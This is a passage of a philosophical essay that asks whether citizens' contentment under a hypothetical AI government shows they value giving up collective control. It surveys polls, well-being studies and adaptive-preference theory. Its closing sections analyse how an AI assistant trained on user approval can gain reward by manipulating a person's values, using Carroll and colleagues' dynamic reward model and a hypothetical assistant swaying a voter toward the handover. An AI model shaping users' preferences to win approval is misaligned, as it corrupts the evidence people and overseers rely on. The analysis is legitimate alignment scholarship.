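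A citizen in year 40 of the example country might not be situationally disempowered. She knows that AI systems govern her, her values may be her own, and she can act on them in her private life. The definition concerns how a person fares within her circumstances, and the researchers note that even a prisoner could be empowered in this sense. A society could therefore have a low rate of situational disempowerment even if its people had completely lost collective control.

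### Feeling more capable

Many regular users would say AI gives them more control over their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. Between April and June 2025, the participants kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them and watched them at home and at work. Participants most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. They described finishing tasks faster, thinking more clearly, managing their emotions and handling other people better.

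They valued these gains more than accuracy. One business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, but it failed to produce one, with ten hours left before the meeting. She kept using it because she credited AI with helping her leave a religious cult and raising her from 60% of her potential to more than 80%. An American medical student whose chatbot made up a figure in its investment advice said he had never trusted it.

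Participants reported fewer gains in their ability to deal with institutions and complex systems, and those who felt more capable in their own lives seldom felt more powerful in society. A German actor described a "feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society. The same technology can therefore strengthen people's sense of personal agency while they feel unable to influence the direction of society. A contented citizen in the example country is in roughly this position.

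The study has no comparison group, and people who had gained nothing from chatbots would probably not have been using them daily. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot. More importantly, the study measures only how capable people feel. One participant was delighted with the help he got in analysing data, but he also caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb".

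### Letting AI make public decisions

Most people polled about AI making decisions want to keep a human in charge. In YouGov's *Survey* (2026) of 1,099 American adults, 23% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions, and 64% trusted it not much or not at all. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, but only 34% would let it assist with hiring decisions, and 26% with parole decisions, even if a human made the final call.

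The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) comes closest to the laboratory method of holding results constant. Most respondents wanted a human involved in reading medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate. They may value human involvement for its own sake. They may also have doubted the premise, just as many people who refuse the experience machine worry that it will break down. A patient who wants a radiologist to look at her scan isn't asking to make the decision herself, so the poll is better evidence that people want human judgement than that they want personal control.

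Support for AI rises when the alternative is a politician. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a survey of likely American voters aged 18 to 39. If AI continued to improve, 41% would support and 49% would oppose a proposal "to take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most public policy decisions, in the wording quoted by The Washington Times (2025). The Christian Post reports that the survey sampled 1,496 people and that 36% would let AI control rights such as those over speech, religious practice and property. The free-market Heartland Institute sponsored the survey, and one of its directors took the result as a sign that young voters feel the present system is failing them. That seems plausible, since someone who says yes may be expressing disgust with Congress more than a considered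 wish for AI government.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world about AI, asked 1,103 people in 69 countries a milder question, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. Respondents also strongly preferred AI that helped them understand issues and make their own choices. The organisation describes another figure, 58%, in two different ways. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* says this is the share of people who trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, while *Democracy and AI*, its review of the same year, says it is the share who think AI could make better decisions than local representatives. One of the two descriptions may be a mistake, and trusting a chatbot more than a politician is a much weaker claim than thinking it should have the politician's job.

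Even the most favourable of these results is far below the 80% who voted for the handover in the example country. The example could still be realistic, since people's views could change as AI systems prove themselves. But such a large majority would need explaining, and the Rasmussen result suggests that voters' dissatisfaction with human government could be part of the explanation.

### Whether people without control stay content

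The best-known evidence that losing control makes people unhappy comes from an American nursing home. *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), by the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, describes an experiment with residents on two floors. The manager told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives. He offered each of them a plant to look after and let them choose which night to see a film. On the other floor, he stressed that the staff would take care of residents. The nurses watered the plants they were given, and the staff picked the film night. Three weeks later, 93% of the first group had improved on combined ratings by staff and residents, while 71% of the second had got worse. After 18 months, 7 of 47 residents on the first floor had died, compared with 13 of 44 on the second.

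Later readers found serious weaknesses in Langer and Rodin's study. Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to the two treatments, so any other difference between the floors, such as a better nurse, could have produced the result. They also had to publish a correction to their analysis of the deaths. On a standard test, chance alone would produce a difference in deaths that large about 9% of the time. Nobody in the study lost control they already had, and one group gained only a little, or was at least told it had some.

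An experiment by Richard Schulz, also from 1976, came closer to testing the loss of control. Schulz divided 40 residents of a retirement home into four groups, and college students visited three of them. One group could decide when the visits happened and how long they lasted, and another knew in advance when to expect them. These two groups did better at first than the other two. But when Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents in the years after the visits ended, the health and enthusiasm for life of those same two groups had dropped sharply, while the other residents had stayed about the same. This suggests that giving people control and then removing it can harm them. However, the study is weak evidence about anything as large as self-government, because each group had only about ten people and the residents lost their visitors along with their control.

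Studies of retirement have much bigger samples. People who retire give up decisions, colleagues and often authority, usually permanently, which is one reason Carlsmith's word for a human withdrawal, "retire", is apt. Comparing retired people with working people is misleading, because illness and unhappiness make people retire early. Better studies use the ages at which people qualify for a pension. Many people retire at those ages, but their health does not suddenly change then, so a jump in satisfaction is probably an effect of retiring. Gorry, Gorry and Slavov used this method on American data in *Does Retirement Improve Health and Life Satisfaction?* (2018) and found that retirement made people more satisfied with their lives.

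Choice seems to matter a good deal to people's satisfaction with life. Bonsang and Klein followed Germans through retirement in *Retirement and Subjective Well-Being* (2012). Those who retired voluntarily were about as satisfied with life as before, because they were happier with their free time but less happy with their income. Those who retired involuntarily became markedly less satisfied. If the handover worked the same way, the eight million who voted for it could well be content, while the two million who voted against it could become less satisfied even with a national average of 8.2.

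Retirees may also lose abilities without becoming unhappy. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Rohwedder and Willis compared older people in the United States, England and eleven other European countries, also using pension rules, and concluded that early retirement worsened their memory. Other researchers have found smaller effects or none, and any decline that does occur doesn't show up in the satisfaction figures.

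The comparison with retirement is limited because a retired person usually gains control of her own time and keeps her vote. The most relevant evidence on collective control comes from Switzerland, where cantons differ in how easily citizens can force a referendum or propose a law. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions* (2000), Frey and Stutzer surveyed some 6,000 residents and found that people were happier in cantons with more direct democracy. They later reported that foreigners, who couldn't vote but lived under the same policies, benefited less, which suggests that citizens enjoyed taking part as well as getting better policies. But Dorn and colleagues, in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited* (2008), found no robust relationship in newer Swiss data. Researchers therefore disagree about whether having more say in government makes people happier, and any effect is small.

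It is therefore quite believable that 95% of the citizens would be content after 40 years without collective control. People who chose to give up a role, and who still run their private lives, often remain satisfied, so the citizens' contentment is poor evidence that they don't value collective control.

### When people value control and give it up anyway

The participants who bet on themselves lost money by doing so, which is some evidence from behaviour, and not just from polls, that people value making their own decisions. A supporter of the handover could still dismiss the polls, because people tell pollsters that humans should decide and then let a chatbot write to their partner.

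Both kinds of behaviour make sense if people place a limited value on control and exercising it takes effort. Suppose someone would pay 60 cents to make a decision herself, but a dollar to avoid the thinking it requires. She will delegate, and she will be right to. Her choice shows that control is worth less than a dollar to her in that case, but not that it is worth nothing.

Delegating a thousand such decisions would leave her $400 better off only if keeping each one were worth the same to her however many others she had already given away. Each probably becomes worth more as fewer remain, because she still runs her own life after delegating one decision but not after delegating them all. She could therefore make a thousand sensible choices and end up in a situation she would have paid a lot to avoid. Collective control makes this problem worse, because each citizen's delegation also weakens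 institutions that the others rely on.

The other difficulty is that people often don't know what they are giving up. Shaw and Nave's participants grew more confident as they deferred to a faulty assistant, and most Claude users who had adopted a false belief showed no sign of realising it. Delegation is better evidence of what a person wants when she knows she is delegating, finds out how the decisions turn out and could easily go back to making them herself. The vote in year 0 meets the first condition, but the 40 quiet years after it may not meet any.

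The example country could learn more by making control equally easy to keep and to give up. In half its towns, chosen at random, AI systems would set the parks budget unless residents asked to do it. In the other half, residents would set it unless they asked the AI systems to. Every town would publish what it spent and what it got, and either group could switch by returning a form. If most towns in both groups ended up with AI budgets, that would show their residents prefer to delegate this decision. If most towns kept the arrangement they were given, that would suggest the long silence after the handover came from inertia and should not count as support.

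## Checking whether contentment reflects a lack of options

By year 40 in the example country, even if a town can take back its parks budget, nobody has had a legal way to take back the national government for twenty years. People often stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to the options available an adaptive preference. If the citizens' contentment depends on such preferences, it may show only that they have got used to the handover.

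### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a vine, can't reach them, and declares them too green. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't reach them, so his preference is a poor justification for excluding him.

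Elster calls a preference adaptive only if it changed unconsciously. In what he calls character planning, someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can have. A runner with a ruined knee might take up swimming and work at enjoying it, while still admitting that running was wonderful. Elster thinks planners tend to raise their opinion of what is available, whereas the fox who calls the grapes sour lowers his opinion of what isn't. Preferences can also change through learning. If a villager moves to the city and prefers it because she now knows both, moving back shouldn't change her mind. If she has only adapted to the city, she will probably come to prefer the village again.

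*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) describes the fox's mistake more precisely. Suppose a driver with a long commute cares more about fuel economy than about an elegant interior, then finds that she can't buy the economical car. She has a good reason to buy the elegant one, but no reason to decide that fuel economy matters less than she thought, because her commute is just as long.

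Some harmless choices look like sour grapes. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, David Enoch (2020) imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose, so she studies philosophy. Her preferences haven't adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. They would have adapted only if she had come to prefer philosophy to composing, so that she would now choose it even if she could become a great composer. Giving something up because it requires more sacrifice than expected isn't adaptation either.

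The 95% figure for the example country doesn't distinguish these cases. A citizen who is content but would still take a parliament back if she could hasn't adapted, and she hasn't endorsed the handover either. As Enoch says of the teenager, choosing the best of the remaining options isn't consent to losing the others. If somebody had robbed the teenager of the chance to compose, her happy career in philosophy wouldn't make that any less wrong.

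### Why Sen and Nussbaum distrust satisfaction

The economist Amartya Sen argued against measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desires because people adapt to deprivation. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, quotes his remark that a hungry, ill and homeless person can still score well on these measures if he has learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Sen's best-known evidence comes from a 1944 health survey near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health, although widows in Bengal were notoriously deprived. Sen took this to show that the widows had learned to expect very little.

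In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, in southern India, for most of her working life. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them. Jayamma didn't protest, because she saw no chance of changing this and no point in getting upset. Someone who judged the kiln by its workers' complaints would have found little wrong with it. Nussbaum attributes preferences like Jayamma's to injustice, ignorance and unreflective habit. She and Sen would rather assess what people are able to do and be.

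It is less clear how common such preferences are. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a study that has followed British people born in 1970. Burchardt found that among sixteen-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But Robeyns also cites David Clark, who found only limited support for the adaptation argument in the evidence from poor countries and thought that evidence hard to interpret.

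The citizens of the example country are much better off than Jayamma. Nothing in the example suggests that they are hungry, ill or underpaid, so their satisfaction with food, health and work needs no special explanation. Adaptation also can't easily explain why satisfaction rose after the vote, because getting used to a loss doesn't usually leave people more satisfied than they were before it. We should be suspicious mainly of what citizens say about self-government, which they can no longer have.

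### Questions to ask about a preference

Philosophers disagree about which adaptive preferences should worry anyone, and their answers give a judge several questions to ask.

Elster asks how the person came to have the preference, and Ben Colburn has tried to explain why the answer matters. He thinks people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is worth pursuing, and that this is undermined by covert influences, which work only if the person is unaware of them. The fox couldn't tell himself "I believe these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing it, but the runner can say "I took up swimming because I can't run" and still enjoy her swim. Donald Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed through covert influences.

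Serene Khader, quoted by Robeyns, defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for her flourishing, and that we don't think a person would have formed in good conditions. Khader keeps flourishing basic and rather vague because people from different cultures agree more about the basics. Jayamma's acceptance of low pay would probably meet all three conditions, but the fox's contempt for grapes wouldn't unless he starved without them.

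One test is whether the person would endorse the preference on reflection. Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and leaves it to the person to judge which ones are. This is the most respectful test, but oppression can also shape a person's reflection. Enoch describes a woman who goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. She wants to do this, wants to be someone who wants it, and has no doubts about either. By this test her preference is entirely her own, but Enoch thinks her lack of doubt shows how deep the oppression goes.

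Enoch's own proposal is to check whether injustice caused the preference. He holds that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust treatment of the person shaped it, and that it is less autonomous the graver the injustice and the larger its role. The injustice has to cause the preference in the right way. If a kidnapper locks someone in a room that happens to contain a piano, and she comes to love playing it, her love of the piano is still her own. Someone can also make a suspect preference her own later, perhaps by understanding where it came from and endorsing it anyway.

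Rosa Terlazzo argues that adaptive preferences need not be bad for the people who have them, which casts doubt on the value of checking whether contentment reflects a lack of options. An experience can change someone so thoroughly that what she now wants really is better for her than what she used to want. Even so, a different experience might have been better for her earlier self.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples are troubling, the reason can't be that the preferences are adaptive. Enoch's examples help make this plausible. The hungry woman would be malnourished however she came to accept it, while a teenager who truly comes to prefer philosophy to composing has adapted without obvious harm. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences involve a distinctive error in reasoning, like the driver's.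 That answers Dorsey on whether adaptation can be a fault in itself, but an irrational preference can still be good for the person who has it. If continuing to long for music would make the teenager miserable, she may be better off without the longing.

### Three residents

To see what difference these tests make, imagine three residents in year 40.

- Ruth was 30 at the time of the vote. She read the terms, including the clause that ended the right of reversal, argued about them for months, and voted yes because she expected fairer courts.
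- Tomas was 35 and voted no. He campaigned for reversal for twenty years because he thought people should argue out their own laws. A few years after the right lapsed, he found that he no longer minded. He now says politics was mostly shouting.
- Ines was born in year 15. She has never lived under a human government and can't see why anyone would want one.

All three are content and say they would keep AI government even if they could have a human one, so each person's preference might be adaptive. In this example, the vote was valid and the AI systems did not influence what any of them wants, since such influence would raise a separate problem.

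Ruth passes every test. She preferred AI government when both options were open, so she can't have formed that preference because the alternative was unavailable. As far as we know, nobody wronged her. Enoch's test counts only injustices to the person who holds the preference, so Ruth's would remain autonomous even if the handover wronged Tomas. Her preference may have become more fixed since year 20, but she had good evidence for it before then.

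Tomas is the person in the country most like the fox. He says that what he lost was never worth having, not that AI government turned out better than he feared, and he began to say so once he couldn't get it back. More innocently, he might have changed his mind after studying twenty years of court records, which would be learning, or deliberately set out to make peace with his defeat, which would be character planning. Surveys from around year 20 could help distinguish these explanations. If opponents' interest in self-government fell sharply just after the right lapsed, while the AI systems governed no better or worse than before, many of them probably had sour grapes.

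If someone explained all this to Tomas, he might say that he is happier now and doesn't want to go back to being bitter. He would then pass Bruckner's test. But Enoch, following Derek Parfit, distinguishes reasons for wanting a thing that concern the thing itself from reasons that concern the benefits of wanting it. If somebody offers you a fortune to want a saucer of mud, you have a reason to want it, but that doesn't make the mud any better. Similarly, Tomas's peace of mind is a good reason for him to keep his preference, but it isn't evidence that AI government is better than human government.

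Under Enoch's own test, Tomas's change of heart is less fully his own if the country wronged him. Losing a referendum isn't an injustice, but losing every future chance to overturn it may well be. Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, gives a counterexample to the test. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prizes his self-sufficiency, but he can't end the persecution alone, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. In time he comes to value working with them so much that he would choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression caused that preference, but it is hard to believe that it isn't his. This is convincing, so proving that Tomas lost his future chances unjustly would give strong grounds for suspicion about his change of heart, but wouldn't prove that it isn't his own.

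Ines is harder to judge because she never wanted a vote, so she has had no change of mind to examine. Elster allows that adaptation can form a preference as well as alter one. She may have adapted to the only arrangement on offer, or she may be someone who would have disliked politics anywhere. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, describes a case closer to hers than the fox. A patient agrees to risky surgery because her parents, her school and every film she has seen taught her that only productive lives are valuable. Her belief is sincere, yet we may feel that her consent isn't completely effective. If everyone around Ines regards human government as a relic, her indifference to it may likewise be sincere but weak as evidence.

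Under Khader's test, if basic flourishing means food, health, schooling and safety, neither Ines nor Tomas has an adaptive preference, because they lose none of these by preferring AI government. Nussbaum counts political participation among the central human capabilities, and a judge who included it in basic flourishing would have to consider the test's other two conditions. Tomas's preference then looks suspect, because he formed it without political rights and held the opposite one when he had them. But we can't say that a person with full political rights would not have formed Ines's preference, because voters had those rights in year 0 and 80% chose to give them up. That vote is the best available evidence of what Ines would have done, though it isn't proof.

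Enoch's test is hard to apply to Ines for a reason Pettigrew identifies. He imagines a social system designed to produce exactly the preferences it will then satisfy. Whether the system is oppressive depends partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, not counting those that are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's test, whether their preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the system is oppressive. Pettigrew worries that there may then be no fact of the matter about either question, however much anyone finds out.

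A judge can avoid the circular reasoning if there is an independent reason to think the country wronged Ines. One possible reason is that each generation owes the next a real chance to change how it is governed. A judge who accepts that principle can call the lapse an injustice to Ines without first examining what she wants. Otherwise, the judge needs another principle or can't use Enoch's test in her case.

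| Test | Ruth | Tomas | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious or covert adjustment to what is out of reach (Elster, Colburn) | Not adaptive | Probably adaptive, unless he learned something or changed on purpose | Unclear |
| Conflict with basic flourishing (Khader), if this doesn't include political participation | Not adaptive | Not adaptive | Not adaptive |
| The same test, if it does | Not adaptive | Probably adaptive | Probably not adaptive |
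| Endorsement on reflection (Bruckner) | Passes | Passes if he stands by it once he knows its history | Passes, but she knows only one system |
| Caused by injustice to that person (Enoch) | Fully her own | Suspect if the lapse wronged him | Suspect if the country owed her the right |
| Bad for the person now (Terlazzo) | Need not be | Need not be, though his earlier self may have lost by the change | Need not be |
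| Adaptation as a fault in itself (Dorsey) | No | No; look for some other fault | No; look for some other fault |

The tests disagree about Tomas and Ines partly because they serve different purposes. *Adaptive preferences* (Terlazzo, 2015) distinguishes accounts that philosophers develop to understand well-being from political accounts meant to help reduce oppression. Someone asking whether Ines has a good life can say yes because she has what she wants and would still want it after thinking it over, but someone asking whether the country treated her fairly needs to know why she has only ever had one option. Ines can have a good life even if the country treated her unfairly, so the fact that she is living well doesn't show that the lapse in year 20 was acceptable.

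The disagreement affects a large part of the 95%. A judge who accepted only the contentment of people who had voted yes would be left with between 27% and 32% of the population, depending on how many of the discontented 5% had voted yes. Many yes voters also thought about the handover much less than Ruth did. But this test would be too strict, because people aged 38 to 57 also spent some of their adult lives with the right of reversal still in force. The contentment of everyone else doesn't show what they would choose if they had a choice, but it isn't evidence against the handover either.

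### The objection that all preferences adapt

Everyone's options are limited, and most people come to like some of what they can get, such as the food they grew up with and the careers they had the talent for. Pettigrew reports the common observation that nearly everyone forms nearly all their preferences in response to their situation, and that many of these are adaptive in the strict sense. If being formed this way were enough to discredit a preference, we would have to discount almost everything anyone wants.

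A critic who dismisses Ines because she has known only one system must be equally suspicious of the wish for self-government among people who live under parliaments today, since they have never had the option of good AI government.

The best reply is that adaptation alone doesn't fail any of the more careful tests. Elster's applies only to changes the person doesn't notice, Khader's to preferences that damage someone's basic flourishing, and Enoch's to preferences that injustice helped to cause. Enoch admits that on a demanding theory of justice, a great many preferences would be less than fully autonomous. He finds this sad but believable, and considers it a problem with politics, not with his theory. That is a fair philosophical answer, but a test that nearly everybody partly fails is little help to a judge who has to compare the country with another one. She would have to use the differences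 in degree that Enoch allows, and ask whether Ines's upbringing limited her more unjustly than growing up under a parliament limits other people.

The objection works better against dismissing the whole younger generation than against being suspicious of Tomas. His earlier preference for self-government can't be sour grapes, because AI government was on the ballot in year 0 and he voted against it. Ruth's preference can't be sour grapes either, for the same reason. People who choose while both options are open provide the best evidence for either side, but from year 20 on, no one in the country had both options.

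### The objection that discounting contentment is disrespectful

Ines is an intelligent adult who says she likes her life, and she might reasonably resent philosophers debating whether she means it. The idea that people don't know their own interests also has a bad political history, since rulers have often claimed to know those interests better. Enoch knew that the phrase "false consciousness" was unpopular when he chose it for his title.

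He replies that the judgement finds fault with a person's situation, not her competence. She can be a full agent, responsible for her choices, and still have too few options or a history of unfair treatment. When Jayamma accepted lower pay without complaint, concluding that the pay was fair would hardly have shown her respect.

Respect also limits what anyone may do about an adaptive preference. Enoch separates two values often grouped together as autonomy: non-alienation, which means that someone's life follows her own deep commitments, and sovereignty, which means that she has the final say. An unjust history can weaken the case that a preference expresses her commitments while leaving her sovereignty intact. That removes one of the usual reasons for leaving her alone, but it isn't a reason to override her. Other reasons for leaving her alone remain, including the likelihood that outsiders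 will get it wrong or make things worse. Some people will reject even this conclusion, and Enoch himself calls it dangerous. But someone judging only whether the handover succeeded doesn't need it, and can discount Tomas's contentment as evidence while still thinking that nobody may force him back into politics.

In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) makes a related case against replacing people's actual attitudes with the ones they would have in ideal conditions. He holds that well-being depends on what people care about, and that this view can explain why the well-being of someone whose preferences have adapted to limited options shouldn't be limited to satisfying those preferences. A judge who agrees can accept that Ines's contentment is real and part of her welfare, and still ask what else might be good for her.

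The disrespect is real when outsiders diagnose adaptation carelessly. Khader lists three mistakes that they tend to make, which Robeyns summarises:

- They treat an outside constraint as a state of mind. A citizen who never talks about self-government may want it badly and see no use in saying so.
- They miss a trade-off. Tomas may still value self-government but value a quiet old age with his grandchildren more.
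- They fail to recognise a good life because it is unfamiliar. Ines may have found forms of friendship or study that leave her no time to miss parliament, and that people in year 0 wouldn't have understood.

Khader proposes talking to the people concerned before deciding anything about them, and working out any change with them. In the example country, this would mean telling Ines what the voters gave up and why some of them objected, then asking what she thinks. Even if she found the argument quaint, her answer would be better evidence than her score on a satisfaction survey, because she would at least know what she was turning down.

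Critics of the handover should also tell Ruth in advance what would convince them. If they treat complaints as proof that the country is failing and contentment as proof that people have adapted, nothing she says could count in the country's favour. The tests avoid this problem, since Ruth passes all of them. A critic who still wants to dismiss her contentment will need an argument that doesn't depend on adaptation.

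## Judging preferences that the AI system helped to form

A critic would have such an argument if an AI system had helped to form Ruth's preference, which the example has so far ruled out. Suppose instead that she spent the months before the vote discussing it with an AI assistant trained to earn its users' approval. Her wish for AI government would then be an induced preference, meaning one that an AI system helped to create in the person it serves.

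### Why approval stops being independent evidence

Approval is evidence that a government is good only if good governments win it more often than bad ones. Suppose that well-run countries report high contentment 90% of the time and badly run countries 30% of the time. A report of high contentment then triples the odds that a country is well run. But suppose AI systems learn to win people over however badly they govern, so that badly run countries also report high contentment 90% of the time. The same report then leaves the odds unchanged. People in both kinds of country may be sincerely content, so we couldn't tell the countries apart with a more careful survey.

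An AI system can also change a person's preferences without anyone planning it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

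Economists often treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that this evidence weakens when an AI system can influence what people want, and that the stronger the influence, the more an evaluator needs independent measures of well-being. In the example country, the rate of wrongful convictions would be such a measure if outsiders calculated it, because the AI courts can't lower it by changing what people want. But it wouldn't show whether Ruth was right to stop valuing self-government, which is the preference in dispute.

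### A model in which values change

Developers often model an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and the system receives a reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the rule that assigns rewards stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let that rule change along with the person. Their model, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

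- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects her judgements, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a moves the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is how highly a person in cognitive state θ rates that step.

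In this model, the system's actions can change the person as well as the world. A person in one cognitive state can rate what happens while she is in another, as someone sober can judge what she does when drunk. If her possible selves disagree about the best course of action, no course is best until somebody decides whose ratings count.

Ruth's case shows why that decision matters. At first she rates keeping human control 7 out of 10 and handing it over 4. After months with the assistant, she rates them 3 and 9. Suppose the assistant advises enough voters like her to decide the result. The country then hands over control if the assistant influences their views, and keeps human control otherwise.

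| Whose ratings count | Leave Ruth's views alone and keep control | Influence Ruth and hand over | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier Ruth's | 7 | 4 | Keep control |
| The later Ruth's | 3 | 9 | Hand over |
| Ruth's at the time | 7 | 9 | Hand over |
| Both Ruths must agree | The earlier Ruth prefers this | The later Ruth prefers this | No agreement, so the assistant leaves her alone |

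An assistant that is scored on Ruth's approval at the time earns 9 if it influences her and 7 if it leaves her alone, although the earlier Ruth would rate the result of that influence only 4. Comparing the 9 with the 7 also assumes that both Ruths use the scale in the same way. If the assistant had only made her rate things more generously, the higher score would not reflect a real gain. The rule that both must agree avoids this problem because it only compares ratings given by the same Ruth.

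The result also depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. Suppose changing Ruth's mind takes a year, during which the handover has begun and she still rates it 4. Over two years, the assistant earns 13 (4 + 9) if it influences her and 14 if it leaves her alone. Over three years, it earns 22 if it influences her and 21 if it doesn't. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two sets of values and a predictable, one-way change between them. If the changed person gives higher ratings on average than the unchanged person ever would, a system that plans far enough ahead always does better by changing the person.

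Restricting systems to short-term plans doesn't prevent all harmful influence, because some of it increases a system's reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's engagement today but makes her distrust later recommendations, so a system that planned further ahead would have an incentive to avoid it.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose ratings count. The table applies each to Ruth, assuming her views would have stayed the same without the assistant.

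| Notion of alignment | Whose ratings count | What the assistant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Influences Ruth if it plans at least three years ahead | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to the whole period | Influences Ruth | Ignores every objection she had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves her alone | Can lock in her first values, or push her into a life she comes to hate |
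| Natural shifts | Those of the selves she would have been without the system | Leaves her alone | Can't help her improve on the values she would have had anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how her values develop | Leaves her alone | Forbids helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Leaves her alone | Allows influence that pays off at once, and can't plan |
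| Privileged reward | One set of values chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to know which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become, each of whom must find the result at least as good as if the system did nothing | Leaves her alone | May allow almost nothing |

Some current training methods resemble the permissive notions. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can resemble final reward, because people rate an answer after any flattery or false confidence in it has already affected them. Coherent extrapolated volition is a form of privileged reward.

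Judging by earlier values, though it looks safer, would stop a therapy chatbot from helping a patient whose initial values included his unhealthy habits of thought. It can also lead an AI system to influence people in ways they come to reject. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served this ambition would push him to write poetry and keep him writing after he had come to hate it. AI systems that always applied the values people held when they voted for the handover would keep governing even if all eight million of those voters changed their minds.

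Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, works in two steps. It first discards any plan that one of the person's possible selves would rate as worse than the system doing nothing. From the remaining plans, it picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This allows influence that every self welcomes. Each of the other seven notions can leave at least one self worse off than if the system didn't exist. But when a person's possible selves disagree sharply, as the two Ruths do, doing nothing may be the only plan left.

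The rule also depends on what "doing nothing" means. Before the vote, doing nothing left human government in place, so the earlier Ruth could veto the handover. In year 40, it might leave AI government in place, and the later Ruth could then veto a return to human control.

A deeper problem is that Ruth's ratings could also describe a very different case. Suppose a shy student rates staying silent in class 7 and joining a debate 4, and after a year with an AI tutor rates them 3 and 9. Any rule that uses only the ratings must treat her the same as Ruth, yet many people would be glad that the tutor had changed her. Carroll and colleagues make this point with two mathematically identical examples, one in which an AI system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and one in which an AI trainer gets Diana to exercise when she is tired. They accept that a fuller description might distinguish such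 cases, but doubt that anyone could include everything relevant in the ratings. Anyone judging the change therefore also needs to know how it came about.

### When a choice changes the chooser

Philosophers were already discussing whose values should count when a choice changes the chooser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and change their core preferences, such as falling in love for the first time. L. A. Paul argues that there is no rational basis for choosing such an experience, since the choice changes the values that would justify it. Voters in year 0 faced a similar choice because they couldn't know what life under AI government would be like, and living under it might change what they cared about.

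The same difficulty affects nudges, which steer people's choices by changing how the options are presented. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, point out that this test gives no single answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. Ruth, for example, would be fairly happy under human government if the assistant had left her alone, and very happy under AI government if it had influenced her. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses the further worry that a person may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed her values.

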